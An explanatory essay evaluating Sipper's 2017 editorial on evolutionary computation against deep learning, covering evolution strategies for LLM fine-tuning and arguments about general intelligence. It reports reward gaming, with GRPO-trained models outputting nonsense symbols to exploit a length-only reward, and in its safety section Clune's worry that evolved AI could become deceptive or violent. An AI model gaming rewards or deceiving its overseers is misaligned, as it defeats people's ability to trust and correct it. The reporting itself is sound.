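# Moshe Sipper's argument that evolutionary computation could be AI's next major transition

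## What the 2017 editorial says

Evolutionary computation (EC) is a family of algorithms that keep a population of candidate solutions to a problem and improve it by inheritance, random variation and selection. The idea is about as old as AI. *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms* (Mitchell, 1996) recounts that several computer scientists came to it independently in the 1950s and 1960s, and that most of them wanted a tool for engineering. Ingo Rechenberg, for instance, used it to tune the design of airfoils. By the 2010s, though, most of the attention and money in AI went to deep learning, which trains neural networks of many layers. In July 2017, *Evolutionary computation* (Sipper, Olson and Moore, 2017) predicted that EC would rise to prominence, calling it "The Next Big Thing".

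Moshe Sipper, the lead author, is a professor at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Israel, and by 2017 he had drawn on biology in his research for more than twenty years. His *Résumé* (2024) lists Swiss grants from 1996 onwards for evolving "cellular machines", later projects on game strategies and Java programs, and six "Humies", prizes for evolved results that can compete with human work, all won before the editorial appeared. From 2016 to 2020 he was also a visiting professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Institute for Biomedical Informatics, where the three authors met professionally. Randal Olson was a postdoctoral researcher there, with a 2015 doctorate in computer science and evolutionary biology. He is best known for TPOT, a program that evolves machine-learning pipelines. Jason Moore was the institute's first permanent director, according to *Leadership Transition in IBI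 and the Department of Biostatistics, Epidemiology, and Informatics* (Jameson, Epstein and Schisterman, 2021). Moore is also an editor-in-chief of BioData Mining, the journal that published the editorial.

In May 2017, two months before the editorial appeared, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked Go player in the world. Sipper and colleagues start from successes like this, citing Go and the processing of radiological images. They grant that deep learning is the "jewel in the crown" of machine learning, but complain that people had forgotten AI's other branches.

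### One generation by hand

Eiben and Smith (2015) explain in *From evolutionary computation to the evolution of things* that building an evolutionary algorithm takes only a few decisions. The designer first picks a representation, a data structure that can hold any candidate solution. The designer then picks a fitness function, which scores each candidate and so determines which ones leave offspring. Finally, the designer chooses how to select parents and how to vary their children.

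A toy problem illustrates how this works. The candidates are strings of six bits, and a string's fitness is the number of ones in it. The best string is obviously 111111, but the algorithm receives only the scores. The procedure below is the simple genetic algorithm from Mitchell's textbook, with smaller numbers. It begins with four random strings.

| String | Fitness | Chance on each draw |
|---|---|---|
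| A: 110100 | 3 | 3 in 11 |
| B: 001011 | 3 | 3 in 11 |
| C: 101110 | 4 | 4 in 11 |
| D: 010000 | 1 | 1 in 11 |

Selection works like a roulette wheel on which each string has a slice proportional to its score. Four spins pick four parents, and the same string can be picked more than once. If the spins pair C with A and then C with B, D leaves no offspring.

Crossover cuts both strings in a pair at the same random point and swaps the parts after the cut. Cutting C and A after the third bit (101|110 and 110|100) gives 101100 and 110110. Cutting C and B after the fourth (1011|10 and 0010|11) gives 101111 and 001010.

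In the *mutation* step, each bit of each child may flip with a small probability. Mitchell calls a rate of one in a thousand fairly typical. At that rate, a flip anywhere among these 24 bits would be rare, but suppose the second bit of 001010 flips, giving 011010.

| New string | Fitness |
|---|---|
| 101100 | 3 |
| 110110 | 4 |
| 101111 | 5 |
| 011010 | 3 |

The total score has gone from 11 to 15 and the best score from 4 to 5. Most of the gain came from selection, since the four chosen parents, with C counted twice, have 14 ones among them. Crossover left that total unchanged because swapping tails only moves ones around, but it put five of them into one string, more than either parent had. Mutation added the fifteenth. Mutation can also restore ones that crossover cannot. Only B had a one in the sixth position, so if the wheel had not selected B, crossover could not have brought that one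 back.

Luck strongly affects each run. In Mitchell's example with eight-bit strings, total fitness rises from 12 to 14 even though the best string of the first generation disappears. Practical runs use populations of 50 to 1,000 and last 50 to 500 generations or more. Researchers usually average over many runs because no two go the same way.

Moving from this toy problem to a serious one mostly means changing what the strings represent. Eiben and Smith note that only the fitness function and the step that turns the stored code into a candidate solution depend on the problem. The stored code can be a list of numbers for the dimensions of a part, an ordering for a delivery route, or a tree that encodes a formula or a computer program. With trees, crossover swaps branches, and the method is called genetic programming, which Sipper uses in much of his own work. Such a process produced an antenna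 for NASA's ST5 spacecraft. The algorithm generated and tested thousands of designs, many with odd shapes that a specialist would have been unlikely to draw. Sipper and his co-authors cite that antenna twice.

### Training by gradient

Deep learning normally improves one candidate, the network, by calculation, whereas EC relies on trial. A neural network is a chain of layers, and each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes them through a simple function. Training starts from random weights. The network processes some examples, and a formula measures how far its outputs are from the right answers. Calculus then gives the gradient, a list of slopes showing how a small change in each weight would change the error. Every weight moves a small step in the direction that lowers the error, and the cycle repeats, often millions of times. For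 example, a network might have a single weight *w* that multiplies its input. With *w* = 1, an input of 2 and a correct answer of 6, the output is 2 and the squared error is 16. The slope of that error with respect to *w* is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so raising *w* slightly will lower the error. A step of 0.05 times the size of the slope raises *w* to 1.8, which brings the output to 3.6 and the squared error down to 5.76. The same calculation works for billions of weights at once, but it needs an error that changes smoothly as the weights change. The six-bit strings above have no slope to follow, because each bit can only be 0 or 1. An evolutionary algorithm can handle them because it needs only a score for each candidate, but it has to find out by trial which changes are improvements.

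### The twelve benefits

After their opening on deep learning, Sipper and colleagues claim that EC "has come into its own over the past decade". Their main support is a survey of ten years of Humies winners. They also list a few applications: the antenna, game strategies, the automatic improvement of software, and bioinformatics. The core of the piece is a list of twelve "important benefits over popular deep learning methods". Each benefit is a one-sentence bullet point, and they follow no evident order, so they are easier to judge when sorted by kind.

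Several of these advantages concern what the user has to supply. EC depends far less than deep learning on a known or discoverable gradient. It needs fewer prior assumptions about the problem. It needs little or no data, because the fitness function can express any criterion; the ones-counting example used a rule and no data set. The user can also build in human expertise where it exists, and the authors cite Sipper's evolved players of the card game FreeCell as an example.

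Others concern the kinds of problem EC suits. EC is good at design from scratch, with the antenna again as the example. It can solve problems that have no known solution and where human experts can offer little or no help. Some versions also handle several objectives at once. An engineer who wants a part to be both light and strong does not have to decide beforehand how much strength to give up for each gram saved. The population can hold a range of compromises, from the lightest to the strongest, and the engineer can choose among them at the end.

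According to the editorial, evolutionary algorithms suit parallel computing, because separate machines can score separate candidates. They are also "anytime" algorithms, meaning that a run stopped early still returns the best candidate found so far. Because representations in EC are flexible, the result can be a model that people can read, provided that the designer chose a readable representation. The editorial itself includes this condition, which is important because an evolved formula of five terms is much easier to read than an evolved neural network.

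The last two advantages are looser. EC works well in combination with other AI techniques, including neural networks, and it is simple enough for non-experts to learn and apply. The point about combination is odd in a list of advantages *over* deep learning, because if EC's merit is that it helps neural networks, then it is a partner of deep learning and may succeed along with it. The authors do not say whether they see EC as a rival or a partner, and the difference matters for judging whether they turned out to be right.

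### What kind of text it is

The piece is about two pages long. It reports no experiments and doesn't itself compare EC with deep learning on any task. The journal printed it under the heading "Editorial", and it reads like one, although one Israeli research portal catalogues it as a peer-reviewed review article. Six of the twelve benefits have no reference, including the claims about gradients, assumptions and data, which bear most directly on the contrast with deep learning. Of the twelve works cited, four have Sipper, Olson or Moore among their authors. Nine date from 2012 or earlier, so they cannot contain a comparison with the deep learning of 2017. The benefits may still be real, but the evidence for them has to come from elsewhere.

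The list also leaves out the drawbacks of evolutionary algorithms. Eiben and Smith, who are equally committed to the field, had published a similar list two years earlier. They describe evolutionary algorithms as free of assumptions, flexible, robust, able to offer several solutions at once and capable of surprises. But they also call evolution "a slow learner" and warn that an algorithm may be formally suited to a problem and still search it badly. They repeat a saying from the field that an evolutionary algorithm is "the second best solver for any problem". A method built by hand for the problem will often beat it, though building that method may take years. The editorial, published in *BioData Mining*, a journal for people who analyse biological data, mentions none of these drawbacks.

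After listing the twelve benefits, the authors predict that EC is "poised to rise to prominence in the near future" and that evolutionary algorithms will be used "far more than they are today". They give no date or measure of use, and they do not explain why benefits that EC had possessed for decades should lead to wider use now. Fogel (1997) did give a reason for a similar forecast in *Practical advantages of evolutionary computation*, where he expected the use of evolutionary algorithms to "become routine" as desktop computers grew faster. Sipper and his co-authors cite a companion paper by Fogel from the same year for further benefits, but they do not discuss whether his prediction had come true in the twenty years since.

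They close with an appeal to nature: evolution by natural selection produced human intelligence, so "surely artificial intelligence will greatly benefit from this process".

### The title

The full title is "Evolutionary computation: the next major transition of artificial intelligence?" The question mark is the most cautious part of the editorial. The text never defines "major transition" or uses the phrase again.

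The term "major transition" comes from evolutionary biology. John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry popularized it in the 1990s as a name for a few steps by which life became more complex. Typically, units that used to reproduce on their own came to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole, as when single cells joined into multicellular organisms. These changes often came with new ways of storing and passing on information. Researchers in EC do use the phrase in this strict sense. ASU News' *Cyber-evolution* (2021) reports that Risto Miikkulainen and Stephanie Forrest listed "major transitions in organizational structure" as one of six hallmarks of Darwinian evolution that digital systems might reproduce.

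Eiben and Smith had already borrowed the phrase "major transition" more loosely in their 2015 review, but they explained what they meant. For them, evolution makes the transition. It moved from living matter into software when people began to run it on computers, and they expected it to move again, into hardware, as robotics and 3D printing made it possible to breed physical objects. In the title of the 2017 editorial, AI makes the transition, but the text doesn't describe AI reorganising itself in the biologists' sense, with old units merging into a new kind of whole. The closest it comes is a single sentence about combining EC with neural networks. "Major transition" here seems to be little more than an evolutionary-sounding way to say "Next Big Thing".

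The editorial predicts that people will use evolutionary algorithms more widely. It makes no claim about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with abilities as broad as a human being's, though its title might suggest one. Using the algorithms for a great many more antennas, timetables and data-analysis pipelines would be enough to fulfil the forecast. The closing line mentions human intelligence but says only that AI will "benefit" from evolution. Sipper first turned to general intelligence in a 2022 essay.

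## Do the claimed advantages over deep learning hold?

### Searching without a gradient

The most important of the twelve benefits is that EC can manage without a known gradient. Deep learning owes much of its success to gradients, so a method that could train the same networks without them would be a real rival. OpenAI researchers published evidence on exactly this point in March 2017, four months before the editorial, although Sipper and colleagues do not cite it. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, trained neural networks with evolution strategies, which perturb numerical parameters at random and move towards the perturbations that score well. The method rests on one equation:

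∇E[f(θ + σε)] = (1/σ) · E[f(θ + σε) · ε]

Here θ is the list of the network's weights, and f is the score a network with those weights earns, such as points in a game. ε is a list of random numbers, one per weight, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. σ sets the size of the random changes, E is the average over all possible draws of ε, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. The left side is the gradient of the average score near θ. The right side gives a way to estimate that gradient from scores alone, by changing the weights at random many times, multiplying each ε by the score it produced, averaging the results and dividing by σ.

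The one-weight network from the earlier example can be used to check this. At *w* = 1 its squared error was 16, with a slope of −16. If the score is minus the error and σ is 0.1, then ε = +1 gives a weight of 1.1, which scores −14.44, and ε = −1 gives a weight of 0.9, which scores −17.64. Multiplying each score by its ε and averaging gives 1.6, and dividing by σ gives 16, which matches the slope of the score from calculus. The calculation used only the error's value at two points, not its formula. The method also works when the score jumps, as points in a game do, because averaging over a neighbourhood smooths the jumps.

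Evolutionary search slows down when there are many weights. Suppose the score is minus the sum of the squares of *d* weights, so that the best setting is all zeros, and the search starts at distance 1 from it. In a moderately lucky draw, the part of a random change that points at the target has length σ and cuts the squared distance by 2σ. But the change also moves all the other weights, which adds about σ²*d*. The net reduction is largest when σ = 1/*d*, where it equals 1/*d*. A lucky draw therefore removes a tenth of the squared distance with ten weights and a billionth with a billion weights, so the number of evaluations grows in proportion to the number of weights.

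Gradient methods avoid this because backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients in deep learning, yields all *d* slopes in one backward pass through the network. Salimans and colleagues estimate that skipping backpropagation saves about two thirds of the computation per episode, so computing a score and all its slopes takes only about three times as much computation as the score alone. In the example, one step of half the gradient lands exactly on the target for any *d*.

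That is a bad case for blind search, and real networks can be easier. Salimans and colleagues point out that the difficulty of the problem matters, rather than the number of weights. For example, feeding a model a second copy of every input doubles its weights without making the task any harder, and evolution strategies behave just as before if the user halves the step sizes.

Their experiments supported this at the scale of the time. On 51 Atari video games, evolution strategies beat the published scores of A3C on 23 and lost on 28, using about as much computation. A3C is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a network acts, collects rewards and uses gradients to make the rewarded actions more likely. Evolution strategies needed three to ten times as much play to match A3C on most games.

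Evolution strategies do not need to be given a gradient, but the equation above estimates one, so it is unclear whether these results count in favour of doing without gradients. Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2017) raised this objection in *Deep Neuroevolution* and tested a genetic algorithm that does not estimate a gradient. It kept a population of 1,000 networks, each with over four million weights, and filled every new generation with randomly mutated copies of the best ones. Across 13 Atari games, the genetic algorithm, evolution strategies and DQN, an older gradient-based method, each had the top score on three, while A3C led on four. However, random search with no selection also beat DQN on three of the games, which suggests that some of them were easy. On a simulated walking robot, the genetic algorithm took about 15 times as long as evolution strategies and still did slightly worse.

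### Fine-tuning language models

Large language models have about a thousand times as many weights as those game players. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, nevertheless applied evolution strategies to every weight of seven models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned these already trained models, which means training them further on a particular task. The task was Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which a player might have to reach 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3, for example by computing 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. In each round, 30 randomly perturbed copies of the model attempted the puzzles. The model was then updated with an average of the perturbations, each weighted by how far its score was above or below the mean.

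Evolution strategies raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points, compared with 21.4 for GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method. GRPO samples several answers to the same question and uses the gradient to make the better ones more likely. The setup appeared to favor GRPO, because Qiu and colleagues tuned its settings separately for each model but used the same settings for evolution strategies throughout.

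A rebuttal came in January 2026. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, ran the same evolutionary code on two small models and four tasks, and GRPO came out ahead in seven of the eight comparisons. Both teams tested these two models on Countdown:

| Model | Team | Evolution strategies | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Qiu and colleagues | 37.3% | 14.8% |
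| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Abdi and colleagues | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Qiu and colleagues | 16.8% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Abdi and colleagues | 15.2% | 37.6% |

For Llama, the two studies report nearly the same score for evolution strategies, and almost all of the difference between their results comes from GRPO's score. The teams may have measured accuracy differently, but a weak GRPO baseline probably explains much of the large lead for evolution strategies in the first study. That study's revised abstract also no longer lists sample efficiency as an advantage of evolution strategies.

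Later comparisons are closer. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model separately on four tasks, and evolution strategies scored 1.5 to 5.2 points higher than GRPO on each. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, gave both methods the same amount of computation. On a set of mathematics tests, GRPO raised single-attempt accuracy from 47.7% to 52.9%, while evolution strategies raised it to 49.9%. With 32 attempts per question, evolution strategies found at least one correct answer 78.9% of the time, against 78.0% for GRPO. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026), by a team that overlaps with the original one, also reports that evolution strategies are more likely to find a correct answer over repeated attempts, on models of up to 32 billion parameters.

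The rebuttal's other criticism was that evolution strategies make models forget earlier abilities. As Abdi and colleagues trained a model on Countdown with evolution strategies, its accuracy on an older test of common sense fell by about 10%, while under GRPO it held steady. Ba and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting to a small training set, and in their own runs the models mostly kept their other abilities. Hoy and colleagues got mixed results after training on four tasks in sequence. General knowledge fell by 3.7 points under evolution strategies and rose by 0.8 under GRPO, but the ability to follow instructions improved under evolution strategies and declined under GRPO. How much a model forgets under evolution strategies seems to depend on the task, the data and the length of training.

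It remains odd that 30 trials per round are enough for billions of weights. *Hyper-ES* (2026) points out that in so many dimensions, practically every random change is almost at right angles to the useful direction. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) found that partway through training, all 30 perturbed copies score worse than the parent, yet the parent keeps improving. Some copies are less bad than others, and those differences still indicate which direction improves the score. Averaging the weighted perturbations keeps the useful part they share and cancels much of the rest. With the team's settings, the resulting step is about eleven times shorter than any of the trial steps, so the sideways movement that spoiled the trials does far less harm.

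The team calculates that a model with 7 billion parameters still moves about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for every unit of useful movement. That would be ruinous in the sum-of-squares example, where the score falls off equally in every direction. It does less harm to language models, apparently because moving their weights in most directions barely changes their answers. Adding more copies barely helps once the population is large enough to keep the remaining damage small, which for these models takes about 30 copies.

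This explanation makes the method look less like natural selection than its name suggests. No copy survives into the next round. When Dailey and colleagues followed only the best of the 30 copies instead of averaging, the model improved more slowly. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) introduced EGGROLL, a variant that uses fewer computing resources by building each perturbation from a few thin matrices. In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) show that EGGROLL recovers the gradient exactly on quadratic functions.

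The practical gain is memory, because evolutionary methods don't have to store the data needed for a backward pass. But *Cooperative Coevolution for Resource-Constrained Agentic LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes standard evolution strategies as often needing substantial GPU time. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) also finds that training stalls when the population is below a certain size, which depends on how finely graded the reward is.

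The editorial's first benefit is therefore real, and it extends to far larger networks than those in the 2017 experiments. But EC has not replaced gradients in training these models. Each of the language models above had already gained most of its abilities through backpropagation, and evolution strategies then adjusted it by estimating a gradient from scores. The advantage is clearest where backpropagation cannot run or where there is too little memory for it.

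### Design and problems without known solutions

The editorial's leading design example is the antenna on NASA's ST5 spacecraft, which had to combine a wide beam with a wide band of frequencies. The 2004 paper that Sipper and colleagues cite reported that the evolved antenna performed comparably to one the mission's contractor had designed by hand. Later NASA tests showed a clearer advantage for evolution, with 93% efficiency for a pair of evolved antennas and 38% for a pair of conventional ones.

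Sipper's own example is FreeCell, a solitaire game in which all the cards lie face up. In 2012 he, Achiya Elyasaf and Ami Hauptman wrote several simple measures of how promising a position looks, such as the number of well-placed cards, and used evolution to find ways of combining them to guide a conventional search. The best solver solved 99.65% of the 32,000 deals in Microsoft's standard set, and the evolved solvers searched over 78% fewer positions than the best earlier program. This strong result supports the editorial's point about adding human expertise, but it also relied heavily on that expertise, since people chose the measures and supplied the search.

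In the third case, from pure mathematics, Lee Spector and four co-authors used genetic programming in 2008 to find certain formulas in finite algebras, small sets of elements with tables for combining them. Their results beat every earlier method by several orders of magnitude, either in the time taken to find a formula or in its length. Sipper and colleagues cite this work for "problems with no known solutions". That slightly overstates it, because earlier methods could also find such formulas, but only slowly or in enormous versions.

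All three are successes for EC, but none was compared with deep learning. The competitors were a contractor's antenna, a hand-written program and older mathematical methods. Gradient-based methods can also find answers that no human supplied, as the Atari players did by learning from the game's score without a list of correct moves. EC's more distinctive strength is working directly on things like bent wires and formulas, where parts can be added or removed and there may be no smooth set of numbers to adjust. Sloss and Gustafson (2019), in *2019 Evolutionary Algorithms Review*, call evolutionary algorithms the "algorithms-of-last-resort", suited to problems so large or tangled that other methods fail, and poorly suited to simple ones. The editorial has a good case on this group if it claims that EC is useful for such problems, not that EC is better than deep learning in general.

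### Data and the fitness function

When an evolutionary algorithm uses no data, its fitness function has to supply the information that labelled examples would otherwise provide. Somebody has to write down the criteria for a good solution, and a computer or a laboratory has to score every candidate against those criteria.

Measuring how well candidates perform can take a lot of time or computation. Such and colleagues allowed their genetic algorithm a billion frames per Atari run, or about 193 days of continuous play at the console's 60 frames a second. In one of the language-model experiments by Dailey and colleagues, the training set held only 800 Sudoku puzzles, but 30 copies of the model attempted all of them in each of 500 rounds, making 12 million attempts. So many evaluations are practical for games and puzzles that a computer can score in moments. If each evaluation means building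 a part or running an hour-long simulation, even a few thousand candidates may be too many.

Writing the fitness function is the other difficulty, because evolution favors whatever scores well, including behavior the designer didn't want. In the 1990s Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that could walk, and selected them for speed. Instead of walking, some grew tall and fell over, which moved them fast enough to earn a high score.

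A score can also mislead a search even when it has no loophole. Such and colleagues tested algorithms on a maze in which a robot scored higher the smaller its straight-line distance to the goal. The direct route led into a dead end, and the genetic algorithm got stuck there. Two gradient-based methods and evolution strategies also failed, so the weakness is not specific to EC.

There is even some evidence that evolution strategies are less prone than reinforcement learning to exploiting flawed rewards. Qiu and colleagues trained a model to give short answers, using a reward that checked only length. If the ideal answer was "Red", any three characters earned full marks. Models trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, sometimes produced nonsense symbols of about the right length unless the researchers added a penalty for straying too far from the original model. Models trained with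 evolution strategies never did, even without the penalty. The team argues that evolution strategies reward regions of good solutions, while a trick that works for one exact setting of the weights tends to fail at nearby settings. So far the evidence comes from one task on one model, and Sims's creatures show that a trick can also be robust.

The editorial's claim about data is therefore correct in a narrow sense. Evolutionary computation works from a score, whereas supervised deep learning needs labelled examples. But reinforcement learning also works from a score, and it trains deep networks with gradients. An engineer who has no data but has an accurate score that takes little compute may reasonably choose either method.

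### Practical advantages

The remaining benefits concern everyday use, and deep learning shares several of them, including the ability to run in parallel. Deep learning also runs on large clusters, but with evolution strategies the machines need to exchange unusually little data. If every machine has the random seeds, each can reconstruct the others' perturbations and needs to send only its score, whereas a gradient method would send a whole gradient. Salimans and colleagues used this to cut the training time of a simulated walking robot from 11 hours on 18 processor cores to 10 minutes on 1,440.

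Being able to stop early gives EC even less of an edge, because a neural network is also usable at any point in training, and researchers routinely save copies as it trains. In the forgetting experiment by Abdi and colleagues, stopping early would have been better for the evolved model, because after about 200 rounds it gained little on the new task but kept losing old abilities.

EC has more to offer when a problem has several objectives. Suppose design A weighs 100 grams and holds 50 kilograms, B weighs 120 grams and holds 70, and C weighs 130 grams and holds 60. B is both lighter and stronger than C, so C can be discarded, but neither A nor B beats the other on both counts. Multi-objective evolutionary algorithms sort the population this way and keep a range of designs like A and B from a single run. Ordinary gradient training optimizes one combined score, so a user who wants several compromises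 usually has to train several times with different weightings, which is more awkward.

Whether an evolved solution is readable depends mostly on how it is represented, a condition stated in the editorial itself. Genetic programming can produce a short formula, which deep learning normally does not, but evolved networks are as opaque as trained ones. Such and colleagues could store a network of four million weights in a few thousand bytes, as a list of the random seeds behind its mutations, but you can't tell from the list how the network plays. The readability advantage is therefore limited to small formulas and programs, and it shrinks as they grow.

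Ease of use is the weakest claim of the twelve. The basic loop is simple, as the six-bit example showed, but it is often hard to make it work. Sloss and Gustafson observe that these algorithms are seldom efficient without knowledge of the problem, and that they grow more complex as designers add it. Salimans and colleagues found evolution strategies "brittle" until they changed how their networks processed inputs and, for some robots, replaced smooth movements with a fixed set of choices. Qiu and colleagues had an easier time, using the same settings for every model, which is evidence in EC's favour. Even so, a newcomer can easily get the few required decisions wrong, and one bad choice can ruin the search.

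## From natural evolution to general intelligence

In the editorial's last sentence, Sipper and colleagues argue that "since evolution by natural selection has given rise to human intelligence", AI will surely benefit from the same process. They assume, without saying so, that evolutionary algorithms resemble natural evolution in the respects that matter, and that a process which once produced intelligence is a good way for people to build machines. None of the editorial's twelve benefits depends on what happened in nature.

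"Benefit" is also vague. It could mean that evolution can produce intelligence, that it is a practical way to do so, or that it is the best way.

The premise establishes that evolution can produce intelligence, because it already has. But that took a planet full of organisms billions of years, in surroundings that changed as they evolved. A program that breeds a thousand bit strings using a fixed scoring rule has little in common with that process beyond inheritance, variation and selection.

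Whether evolution is practical depends on how much time and computation it needs, which can't be inferred from the premise. Water carved the Grand Canyon, so water can cut through rock, but a road builder who diverted a river across a hillside would wait millions of years for the road. Engineers now cut rock with very high-pressure water jets, but nobody could have known from looking at the canyon whether a faster method existed.

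The claim that evolution is the best way to general intelligence has the least support, since one success doesn't show that a method is better than its competitors. Supporters of deep learning can also argue from nature. People acquire language, arithmetic and most of their other knowledge by learning during their lifetimes, so the human brain is as good an argument for learning as for evolution.

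### Evolution, development and learning

Twenty years before the editorial, Sipper, Sanchez and colleagues (1997), in *A Phylogenetic, Ontogenetic, and Epigenetic View of Bio-Inspired Hardware Systems*, distinguished three levels of organization in living things. The phylogenetic level is the evolution of genetic programs over generations. The ontogenetic level is the development of a single organism from its first cell. The epigenetic level is learning during an individual's life, though biologists now mostly use "epigenetic" for chemical changes that switch genes on and off. They used the three levels as axes for classifying bio-inspired hardware, and the scheme became known as the POE model.

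Machines can combine the axes. In an essay on the model, Sipper places evolved neural networks on the plane between evolution and learning, and evolving hardware that can also grow or regenerate on the plane between evolution and development. His example of a system that combines all three is a neural network running on a grid of self-replicating cells with an evolving genome.

In these terms, deep learning belongs on the learning axis and EC on the evolution axis. Human intelligence needed evolution and learning, as well as a body and brain that could grow. The 1997 model therefore fits the facts better than the editorial's last sentence, which attributes human intelligence to natural selection alone. The model also suggests that EC and deep learning are complementary, which the editorial leaves open.

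Sipper's popular book *Machine Nature* (2002) starts from the more modest observation that computers are rigid and cope badly with anything outside their programming, whereas organisms "from bacteria to bumblebees" adapt. He concludes that engineers should borrow from biology, but evolution is the main subject of only the first two of the ten chapters on particular technologies. The others cover subjects such as learning, self-repairing hardware and artificial immune systems. This argument is easier to defend than the editorial's, because each borrowed idea can be useful on its own and none has to lead to human-level intelligence. Sipper was also more patient in 2002, writing that research might bear fruit "20 or 30 years hence", while the editorial promised prominence for EC "in the near future".

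Sipper took up general intelligence directly in "Artificial General Intelligence: Pressure Cooker or Crucible?", published in the IEEE's magazine *Computer* in July 2022. According to the abstract, nature's design of general intelligence rests on five pillars, which AI researchers should "melt" together with computational "heat". The abstract does not name the pillars. Sipper's view has clearly changed since 2017. He now attributes general intelligence to a combination of ingredients, which is closer to his 1997 model, and acknowledges that combining them will take a lot of computing power.

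### Algorithms that generate AI

Jeff Clune, whom Sipper cites, developed the argument from nature in much more detail. *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) contrasts two ways of reaching general AI. On the "manual path", researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time, and a team must eventually combine them. Clune lists dozens of these blocks, including attention mechanisms, memory and planning, and acknowledges that the list is partial. The alternative is an AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, which would learn the blocks itself. Clune calls this the only approach "that we are certain can work", because evolution on Earth was such an algorithm.

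Sipper's proposal has three components. One is to let an algorithm search for a neural network's architecture, meaning how its parts connect. By 2019, such searches had produced networks that outperformed human-designed ones on standard image recognition tests.

Another is to learn the learning algorithm itself. An outer loop adjusts a network across many tasks so that it learns new ones faster, and an inner loop learns each task. Clune compares the outer loop to evolution and the inner loop to an animal's learning, which are two of Sipper's three axes. He accepts that the outer loop, like evolution, will be slow and wasteful, provided it produces a learner that needs only a few examples, as people do.

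The remaining pillar, which Clune considers the hardest, is generating the environments in which the learner trains. He describes an early attempt called POET, in which simulated robots learn to cross obstacle courses. It starts with one easy course and one robot. Once the robot does well enough, POET copies the course and changes it slightly, perhaps by widening a gap. It discards the new course if it is too hard for every robot or too easy for any of them. If the course is kept, a copy of the robot that does best on it starts training there, while the original keeps practicing on the old course. Robots can later move between courses, and a newcomer often outperforms a local robot that had stopped improving.

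Clune thought his path was more likely than the manual one to reach general AI first, though with "high uncertainty". His main reason was that learned systems tend to overtake hand-designed ones as computing power grows. In computer vision, for example, researchers spent years designing detectors for edges and textures, but from around 2012 networks that learned their own detectors replaced the hand-designed ones. He also argued that small teams could start work on AI-GAs immediately, whereas assembling dozens of hand-made parts might take an effort like the Apollo program.

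The most general AI systems of 2026 are language models, which fit neither path neatly. They gained most of their abilities through backpropagation, learning mainly from text that people had written. Their designers did not have to assemble dozens of separate modules, but the models did not invent their own training environments either. Clune had allowed that the manual path might need only a few building blocks, but he added that this would vindicate the AI-GA approach, which makes his forecast hard to refute. A narrower version, in which general AI comes from algorithms that generate their own environments, does not describe how these models got their start.

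Clune also insists that AI-GAs are not an "evolutionary approach", since either evolutionary algorithms or gradient methods could run the outer loop. This is a serious problem for the editorial's inference, because even if natural evolution shows that a slow outer process can produce good learners, it doesn't follow that the process has to be EC. Clune drew the distinction partly because he feared that machine-learning researchers would dismiss the idea if they associated it with evolution.

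### Safety

Clune thinks his own proposal is more dangerous than the manual path. An AI-GA is meant to become a runaway process, and someone might combine the right ingredients with enough computing power before realizing it. The designers would also have less control over the values of whatever emerged. If they copied nature's competition for survival, they might get an AI that is violent or deceptive because those traits helped its ancestors win. The result would probably be harder to understand than a machine people built piece by piece, although Clune concedes that ordinary neural networks are already so opaque that the difference may not matter. He also worries that the simulated creatures might suffer, as animals suffered enormously during the evolution of human intelligence. He published anyway because he thought people would probably pursue the fastest path to AI regardless, and that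 society should prepare for it.

*Machine Nature* has a chapter on who is in charge when evolution runs freely in a computer. But in *Artificial intelligence*, a second editorial for BioData Mining, Sipper and Moore (2017) concentrate on the everyday failings of AI in medicine. They warn against removing humans from the loop, pointing out that changing a single pixel can make a neural network mistake a car for a dog. They also return to four issues that Sipper and Edmund Ronald had raised around 2000: whether people can trust an AI system, how it fits into social life, whether it has a stable identity, and who is responsible for what it does. They end by calling talk of AI dethroning humans an exaggeration. Sipper expressed a similar view in a Newsweek article, *The Aliens Have Landed* (Sipper, 2019), whose headline continues "But They're Not Smart Enough to Take Over".

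### How much computation evolution used

Repeating natural evolution on a computer would take an enormous amount of computation. In *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation animal nervous systems have done since they first appeared. By her estimate, they typically performed about 10²⁵ operations per second in total, mostly in tiny creatures such as worms, which have few neurons but exist in huge numbers. Over roughly 10¹⁶ seconds, that comes to 10⁴¹ operations.

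Cotra's total is 200 trillion times larger than the roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations that the research group Epoch AI estimates were used to train Grok 4, one of the largest AI models of 2025. If the biggest training runs grew fivefold every year, they would take about 20 years to reach Cotra's total, and the money and electricity would probably run out long before then. The total also covers only nervous systems, and a simulation would have to compute the terrain, weather and chemistry as well.

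The usual reply is that nobody needs to repeat all of evolution. Natural selection did not specifically target intelligence. It also shaped shells, stomachs and immune systems, and a clever animal could easily die in a drought before it bred. Engineers can skip billions of years of single-celled life by starting with neural networks, and they can run generations much faster. Clune predicts that a better understanding of what environments contributed will "shave orders of magnitude" off the computation. Cotra gave the evolutionary estimate about a tenth of the weight in her forecast and put most of the rest on estimates of far less computation.

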